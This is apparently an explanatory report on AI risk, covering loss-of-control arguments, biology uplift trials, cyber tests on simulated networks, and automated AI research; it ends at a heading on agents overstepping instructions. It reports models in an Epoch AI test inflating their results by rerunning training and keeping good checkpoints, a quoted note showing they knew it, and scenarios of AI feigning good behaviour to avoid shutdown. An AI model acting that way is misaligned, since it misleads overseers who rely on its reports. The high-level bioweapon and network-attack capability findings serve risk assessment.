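Imagine a government that asks such a system to run its economy. Ministers can still reject any proposal, but they can't follow the reasoning, and the economy does worse every time they overrule the system. After a while they approve everything. The ministers then decide very little, even though nobody has seized power and the off switch still works.

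People rely on experts whose work they can't judge, such as surgeons, but other surgeons can review that work and medical boards can punish negligence. If an AI system were far more capable than any person, the only competent reviewers might be other AI systems, and people would need grounds for trusting those too. This argument holds even without a hostile machine or instrumental convergence. It depends on a large gap in ability, so tools that help people check an AI system's work would weaken it.

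### Why the speed of progress matters

Engineers usually make a technology safer by learning from its failures. Carlsmith expects the same with AI. He thinks systems might steal money or seize control of infrastructure, and that people would respond with recalls, laws and international agreements. He cites the retreat from nuclear power after accidents to show how strongly societies can react. These corrections could well prevent a catastrophe, but they take time.

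Recursive self-improvement could shorten that time. Suppose developers need two years to notice a kind of failure, find its cause and adopt a remedy. If capability doubles every two years, the remedy arrives when systems are twice as capable as the ones that failed. If AI systems doing research shorten the doubling time to three months, capability doubles eight times in those two years, and the remedy has to work on systems 256 times as capable. A company three months ahead of its rivals would also have a much larger advantage, so its carelessness would be more dangerous.

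Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that once a single system matches the best human AI researchers, its owner can run hundreds of thousands of copies around the clock. He thinks progress from human-level AI to far more capable systems might then take only months. OpenAI also expects AI research done by AI to set the pace of progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

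Adding researchers does not always speed up research proportionally. If thinking and writing code take half the time needed for each advance, and experiments take the other half, making the thinking and coding instant only doubles the pace. Omohundro also notes that a system could permanently change its own goals through a small mistake in rewriting itself, which gives a capable system a reason to be careful. Neither point rules out a fast acceleration, and loss of control doesn't require one. A slower pace would still leave more time for correction, which is the main theoretical case for pacing.

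### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people who worry about AI escaping human control confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved as social animals that competed for status, food and mates. An AI system has no such history, so LeCun and Zador think it would want to dominate only if someone built that desire into it. LeCun has also argued that engineers would give systems objectives that include safety constraints, and would correct mistakes as they found them, as they do with other machines.

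Bostrom agrees with much of this. He warns against assuming that machines have human passions, and dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" for that reason. People have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them because not filing would interfere with other things they want. A system could try to prevent its own shutdown for the same kind of reason. The objection works against stories about machines that crave power, but not against the argument from usefulness.

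LeCun's point about safety constraints is stronger, since a system with a well-chosen constraint would have a reason to leave people in charge. Bengio replies that nobody can write such a constraint completely. When the constraint conflicts with its goal, a capable system will search for a reading that permits what it needs, as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in tax law. Governments close legal loopholes after companies exploit them, but they might not get many chances against a superhuman system. Bengio also points out that even if intelligence alone doesn't produce a goal of self-preservation, a few people might deliberately give an AI that goal because they would welcome its rule.

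Bengio thinks the burden of proof lies with those who say there is nothing to worry about, because the stakes are so high. That is a reasonable rule for deciding how cautious to be, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. A critic could also ask for equally strong evidence that a restriction with serious drawbacks would help.

### Capability, power and the means of control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a different step, the one from capability (what a system can do) to power (its ability to change the world around it). A system that plans brilliantly has little power without money, access to other computers or permission to act, and people decide whether to grant these. People also use AI to increase their own abilities, so an AI system should be compared with people using other AI systems.

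Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are many forms of control between locking a system away and trusting it completely. A company can limit an AI agent to the permissions its task requires, monitor what it does, require approval for important steps and install automatic cut-offs. Engineers already use similar methods for software and dangerous machinery, and none of them requires the system to have perfect goals. They also doubt that a system which disastrously misread instructions would get important responsibilities, because it would have failed at smaller jobs first. Businesses have their own reasons to avoid unreliable agents.

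A capable AI system could acquire power that nobody meant to grant it. Carlsmith lists several ways, including paying or deceiving people, hacking, and coordination among many copies. He adds that a system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful services. A record of good behaviour might not show that a system is safe, because one with long-term aims could do its job faithfully for years to avoid being shut down, then change course once it expected disobedience to succeed. This scenario is coherent, but it requires long-term aims, skilful deception and a failure of every check, so its probability depends on what the checks can detect.

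Commercial pressure could also weaken the checks. Monitoring and human approval cost money and slow an agent down, and Carlsmith worries that careful developers would fall behind careless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods might then fail to protect everyone, even if they work wherever people use them. A law requiring all developers to use these methods would remove part of the careful developers' disadvantage. It would restrict how companies use AI without stopping them from training more capable models.

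## Trials of whether AI helps untrained people in biology

Experiments can partly measure how far AI can bring a novice towards an expert's ability. By mid-2026, research groups and AI companies had published at least eleven trials of how much AI helps people with biology tasks. In most of them participants answered questions or wrote plans, and few trials had participants work in a laboratory.

The early studies all tested planning rather than practical work. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, an American research organisation, asked 36 people of varying expertise to plan a biological attack, and found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. That year OpenAI gave similar planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically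 significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. The models tested are long obsolete, and neither study could show whether a better plan would enable anyone to complete the practical work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran from June to August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off, while the other 76 people could use only the internet. Random assignment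 makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in results would suggest an effect of AI rather than a difference in talent.

Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but staff taught them only safety. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

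There were five tasks, none of which involved a dangerous pathogen. Three of them together model the core of the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed all three. Only four people with AI did so, and five without it. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, also published the success rate for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
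|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |

The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%), but that comparison is weaker evidence because the people who dropped out of one group may have differed from those who dropped out of the other.

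The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A model that counted only the furthest step each person reached gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

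### How to read nine completions

The P value for the main result was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well in about 76% of such trials. This is not the same as a 76% chance that AI is useless. The trial gave no evidence that AI helped people complete the core tasks, though that isn't good evidence that it didn't help.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of novices' completion rate with AI to their rate with the internet alone runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% succeed with the internet alone, the rate with AI could plausibly be anything from under 2% to about 17%. A tenfold gain is therefore very unlikely, at least for these models, tasks and people, but a doubling is still plausible.

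Hong and colleagues had expected many more completions, and chose the number of participants on the assumption that 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate predictions. These forecasters typically expected 12% and 27%. With so few completions, one or two lucky participants could change the comparison substantially. The AI group would have needed about 13 completions, against the internet group's five, for a statistically significant result. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

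After seeing the low numbers, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. On the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). For the three core tasks combined, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 9%. An analysis chosen after seeing the results deserves less trust than a planned one, because the researchers could have chosen many others. Still, this one agrees with the step-by-step results. The AI of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little in the laboratory, but it clearly did not make most of them competent virologists.

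### A large gain on computer-based tasks

A study from the same month, done entirely on computers, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard questions and design problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. That figure is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

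The novices nevertheless did better than experts on three of the four sets of questions that allowed a comparison. On practical virology problems, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. On general molecular biology, the novices scored 25% and the experts 33%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues or AI, so their scores understate what they could do at work.

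This study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and without it, while the other 47 mostly did one task each. All participants knew whether they were in the AI group, and some had tested AI models before. These weaknesses could have inflated the gain but probably do not explain all of it, since the AI users did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, where all participants received the key research paper at the start, those with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%. AI may therefore have helped mainly by finding and explaining things that a novice with a search engine would miss.

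About 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards barely hinder misuse in realistic situations. The evidence doesn't establish this, because test questions about biology may not trigger the refusals that a request for help with a weapon would.

### Why both results can be true

The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells look healthy and how to handle them without letting in bacteria. Watching a demonstration may teach such skills better than reading. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, the participants with AI came to think it less helpful, and those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

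But tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge. A shortage of skill also doesn't reduce the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. Suppose success needs both a sound plan and the skill to carry it out, only one novice in ten has the skill, and AI raises the share with a sound plan from 20% to 60%. Overall success goes from 2% to 6%, so AI still triples it. The shortage of skill makes that gain harder to detect among 153 people, but if the true ratio was close to one, AI probably did little to improve the plans.

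One likely reason is that the internet already explains standard laboratory methods well, whereas almost no one with only a search engine could answer the questions in the computer trial. Another is that the AI gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at a planning step in the DNA task that needs no practical skill, choosing which materials to combine and how.

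The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested both right and wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. That is a success rate of 41% for the practical part, compared with 21% if all 56 are assumed to have had a workable plan. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. But some of what looked like a lack of practical skill was bad advice from the models, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

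Novices also used the tools poorly. They often can't recognise a wrong answer or work out what to ask next, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though the models could interpret photographs of experiments. But people who exchanged more text with the models or uploaded more pictures were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the computer trial, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so people must sometimes have rejected good advice or failed to ask for it. If users get better at asking for good advice and recognising it, uplift could grow even if the models don't improve.

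### Smaller trials

A laboratory trial can turn out very differently when the task is easier, as a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico shows. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without finished the three-day procedure. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished, and chemical tests confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

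A difference of one person means very little, and experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw than for its result. An earlier version of the AI system, which could watch through a camera and talk, repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. The later version gave such long answers that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues think trials should concentrate on recording where people fail and why, because people and laboratories vary too much for a simple test of significance. This is good advice for designing safeguards, but a government that wants to know how big the effect is still needs trials with large numbers of people.

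The company Reflection AI ran a written trial before releasing its open-weight model Beam, and described it in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a competing open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

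Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The trial can't support that conclusion because no group worked without AI. It can only compare the two models, and with ten people per model it does so poorly. The company treats the score of 56 as an outlier, which is sensible when comparing averages. But that score may be the most important result for judging the risk of misuse, since an attack needs only one person who does unusually well. A larger trial could show whether the person who scored 56 was lucky, already knew something relevant or was good at using AI.

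Trained people may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview and other models, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable. By mid-2026 nobody had published a trial of trained biologists working with AI in a laboratory. This gap is serious because someone with half the necessary skills needs less help than a complete beginner, so researchers who test only novices could notice the danger too late. But there are far more novices, and even a small gain among them could make many more people capable.

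### What the trials leave out

All the laboratory trials use harmless substitutes for dangerous work. The virus in the Active Site trial cannot replicate by itself and is generally easier to make than influenza. Participants received their equipment and materials, and they did the core tasks separately, without having to use the product of one in the next. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and supplies and then get every stage to work together. Someone who can complete the core tasks is therefore still far from being able to start a pandemic.

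Other conditions made the work harder than it might be for an attacker. Participants had eight weeks, could study only during the sessions and could not ask anyone outside for help. They worked for an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing the study, whereas someone with a strong motive might persist for years. These limits applied equally to both groups, so they need not distort the comparison, but they make the 5% or 7% who finished the work a poor estimate of how many determined people could.

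The most awkward limitation is the age of the models tested. Four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was running, according to an essay by co-author Luca Righetti for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by December the models they tested were well over a year old. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is far too short for a trial of this kind.

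### What would settle the question

A future trial needs enough successes to tell a dangerous effect from no effect. Righetti suggests a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result with clearer implications for policy. The table shows roughly how many people a trial would need for a 90% chance of detecting each of three effects, if 6.6% again succeed without AI and the significance threshold is the same.

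| True effect of AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points more | 22% | 90 |
| Twice the success rate | 13% | 350 |
| 1.32 times the success rate | 9% | 2,700 |

A trial slightly larger than the last one could therefore detect a dramatic change, but confirming the small gain estimated in that trial would take thousands of people. Researchers can make differences easier to detect without adding participants by including tasks that about half of people can do. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, a task that almost nobody can do without AI. That works well if AI has a large effect, but otherwise hardly anyone in either group will succeed. A trial could use both kinds of task.

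A result would be reassuring only if the whole range of plausible effects lay below a level that governments and companies had agreed on beforehand. A lack of statistical significance would not be enough. The trial would also have to use current models without safeguards, people who had practised with them, and harmless tasks joined into one continuous project. It should include trained biologists as well as novices. A large gain under those conditions would be strong evidence that AI enables more people to do dangerous work.

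Righetti thinks the main obstacle to running these trials is a shortage of people who can organise them, not cost. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so adding another model is cheap once the participants are there. In the essay for METR he proposes running a trial about every six months, testing several models together, and using quicker tests in between. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary, because building them takes months.

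His schedule suits models that stay on their developers' computers, because the developers can tighten the safeguards after a bad result. A trial of an open-weight model would have to finish before the model's release.

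## Tests of what AI models can do

Trials with volunteers take too long to run before each release, so release decisions depend mainly on tests of the models themselves. The tests most relevant to restricting AI development measure how well models can solve biology problems, break into computer networks, and do AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement.

### Questions about viruses

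The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and failed experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. In the published results, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%. The virologists' low score could mean that the questions are very hard. It could also mean that experts disagree about some of the answers, which would make every score harder to interpret.

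The result counts against the view that models know only what is in textbooks, because a beginner would normally ask a supervisor why an experiment failed. But models released at about the same time gave novices little practical help in the 2025 laboratory trial, so scoring twice as high as experts on a test doesn't mean a model will help much in a laboratory.

Newer scores are hard to compare with that one. For its November 2026 report, Reflection AI tested its open-weight model Beam on only the 107 questions that need no pictures, out of 279 in the version it used. Experts score 21.1% on those 107. The company describes Beam as among the highest-performing models on the test. If so, people can now download a model with virology knowledge close to the best available. Small differences between models mean little, because with 107 questions a score near 50% has a margin of error of more than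 nine percentage points either way. Reflection AI also used the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. That test is more directly relevant to engineered pandemics, but it also measures only knowledge.

Other tests require a model to do part of the work. On one of these, ABC-Bench, every AI agent did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments, getting past the screening of DNA orders, and writing instructions for laboratory robots. Chan and colleagues also describe three laboratory checks in which a robot following an OpenAI model's instructions assembled DNA correctly. Most novices in the laboratory trial failed at a similar task by hand, so robots could eventually reduce the need for tacit knowledge, though an attacker would have to obtain a robot.

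### Viruses designed with AI

In 2025 researchers used AI to design complete, working viruses. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The researchers started from a small, well-studied phage and used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. In laboratory tests, 16 of the designs worked. Chan and colleagues see this as an important step from designing single components to designing whole biological systems.

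They also cite a later finding by Black and colleagues that the working genomes from Evo 2 stayed close to those of known viruses. This makes the achievement less impressive as invention, but the safety concern remains, because a modest change to a dangerous virus could matter a great deal. Steph Guerra responded to further reports of AI-designed viruses in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026), which argues for building layered defences before the ability to make biological weapons becomes "undeniably advanced".

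Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. Such a pathogen would have to multiply in people, spread between them, make them seriously ill and get past existing immunity. A working phage is not evidence that AI can design a pathogen with any of these abilities, but it does show that a model can get thousands of DNA letters right at once, which was one of the obstacles.

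These results pose a problem for proposals to restrict frontier models, because Evo is a specialised model that a limit on general-purpose systems would not cover. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology from 76 countries. Of the advanced tools that its compilers examined closely and judged potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Safeguards on such tools can also be partly undone. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability with further training.

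Frontier models could still matter by helping people use the specialised ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes two dangers in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). An agent could let more people use the tools by choosing and operating them for those without training. It could also help experts design something worse than they could alone. The Forum reports that agents can already do the first steps of choosing and running such tools. It recommends testing agents and biological tools together, since separate tests could miss what the combination can do. Checks on DNA orders apply whichever tool produced the design, but they need updating because older screening software looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences and may not recognise a redesigned one.

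### From a small network to a hardened one

The AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation, builds simulated company networks and has models attack them. Its earlier tests were separate puzzles, each requiring the model to find and exploit one weakness. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. A real attack is harder than a puzzle because the attacker has to complete dozens of steps in order across several machines.

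The institute's first such network, The Last Ones, represents a small and weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them. The model did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The table shows how often models have taken over each network since then.

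| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
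| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The middle rows come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. An improvement from three successes to six could easily be luck with so few attempts, but no earlier model had beaten Cooling Tower. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the success of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 indicated that the progress was not limited to one company's models.

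Zero Energy is a much harder test. Specialists reviewed the security of its design, and its builders planted no way in, so a model has to find a weakness that they overlooked. In December 2026 the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both of OpenAI's Astra models had taken over Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

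Twelve successes in 12 runs make it very likely that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is above about 78%. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, since all the runs were on the same one. If Zero Energy contains a kind of mistake the model is good at finding, the model could succeed there every time and often fail elsewhere. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of targets based on real systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, which is far more than the 34 GPT-5.6 Sol solved but still fewer than half.

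### How a real attack would differ

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out three conditions that made the Zero Energy test easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The absence of defenders may be the most important limitation of these tests. If an attack involves 30 steps that someone might notice, and a security team has a 5% chance of catching each one, the attacker gets through unseen only about 21% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and a model that had to avoid detection might learn to act more quietly. But the institute acknowledged in April that its networks imposed no penalty for setting off alarms, so its tests give little indication of how well models would do this.

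OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get round its refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. But repeated attempts aren't independent, and they may draw attention to the account. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The safeguards are therefore a real obstacle to misusing the public version, but they would offer much less protection if someone stole the model or released an equally capable one with open weights.

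Even so, the result is alarming because it cost so little to achieve. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9. If a typical attempt on a real company cost $200 and only one in a hundred succeeded, an attacker with $200,000 could expect to break into ten companies. Criminals who don't care which company they extort could accept a failure rate that would make the model useless for attacking one particular target.

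A company could also have such a model attack its own network. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to reassess their resilience after the results. Defenders have an advantage over attackers because they can give the model full information about the network and let it work undisturbed. Zero Energy also provides these conditions, so it resembles a security check fairly well, even though it is a poor imitation of an attack.

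The tests show what a model can do when told to attack, but not whether it would attack without being told. Incidents such as the one involving OpenAI's agents help to answer that second question.

### Can models do AI researchers' work?

AI research includes a lot of engineering, such as writing code and running experiments, and models have become very good at this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models try to reproduce published results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum 15 months later. Reproducing a result is easier than discovering one, because the researcher knows what to aim for and can tell when the work is finished.

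*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way to train language models after their initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a recent method invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

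On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from breaking the spirit of the task. Correcting for both lowers the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept the good ones. This can make a useless method look successful. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. The models' notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. One of Fable 5's notes describes the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. A company that relied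 on such research would have to check all of it, which would use up much of the time saved.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably learned about the human method in training, but they also failed to match it fully. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

This is good evidence that the models could not reliably replace a research team, but it covers a single discovery. Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and most research ideas fail. It would be fairer to compare the models with human researchers given the same starting point and budget, many of whom would probably also find nothing as good. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds evidence from two other case studies, in which agents tackled the central questions of two unpublished papers and the papers' human authors judged the results. The agents did all the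 engineering without help, but the authors rejected both answers.

The newest models have similar weaknesses on more ordinary work. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the group's own research, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). As long as people have to supply this kind of judgement, AI systems can't run the whole process of building their successors, though they could still make it much faster.

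### Speeding up research at Anthropic

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. It didn't do any of the measured work entirely by itself.

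The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken over. Claude may not be a neutral judge of its own importance, since Epoch AI found it overstating its own research results. A constant bias would affect the February figure too, so the rise is better evidence than the level. But the rise may look more sudden than it was, because small improvements could move many tasks across the line between helping and leading at about the same time.

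How much Claude speeds up research depends on how much time it saves, as well as on the share of tasks it leads. Suppose all tasks take equal time. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If those tasks took half as long as before, research would go only about 1.15 times as fast. The total effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work and was a collaborator or more on at least 90% of all tasks.

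METR made a more direct estimate of the speed-up. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. On a combined index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4.

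METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast; if it is 1.4 times as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the central judgement, although METR could publish its overall conclusions freely.

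These results suggest that a weak form of recursive self-improvement has begun, in which AI systems help people build better ones sooner. If AI doubled the speed of research and that speed then stayed constant, each year would bring two years of progress. For the feared acceleration to happen, each generation of models would have to speed up research by more than the last, and by enough to make up for discoveries becoming harder. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The Epoch AI experiment suggests that good judgement about ideas could be a bottleneck, at least until models improve. The two findings are compatible because most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where models are strongest.

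Such progress is becoming difficult to measure. Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take 16 hours or more, according to METR, which is near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks take more time to design and need expensive human experts for comparison, so the tests fall behind when they are most needed.

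### From results to thresholds

Companies use such tests to decide whether a model has passed a capability threshold. A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest level for cyber capability, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence about the second condition but is less relevant to the first, which concerns many real systems.

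When OpenAI first assessed Astra, it said it could not rule out the Critical level. In 2025, several developers had treated the same kind of uncertainty about biological weapons as a reason for stronger safeguards. But as tests become too easy, companies will be able to rule out less and less. A policy of restricting any model whose danger cannot be ruled out could therefore restrict almost every new model, including some that are not dangerous.

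Whether a model has crossed a threshold also depends on who interprets the evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of the risk from AI that automates research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for such AI. Google's description of its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted by FutureSearch, lists both of Google's thresholds for AI research as not reached. Each company defines its thresholds differently, so these judgements can't show which company's models are closer to danger.

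A threshold works best if ability grows gradually enough for a company to prepare. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every completed run with GPT-6 Astra. A company that counted only full successes would have had no warning. Counting completed steps, as the institute did on The Last Ones, can reveal progress earlier, and so can testing models on a series of increasingly difficult networks. Partial scores are less useful as a warning in biology, because nobody knows what score on a virology test corresponds to a real ability to make a weapon. Companies therefore need a large safety margin there, and its size is a matter of judgement that more test questions won't settle.

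## AI systems overstepping their instructions in tests and real incidents

Until 2026, most evidence on whether models break rules without being asked came from staged tests, in which researchers set up an artificial situation and record what the model does. Since then, several companies have reported real incidents. In the largest, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

### Staged tests

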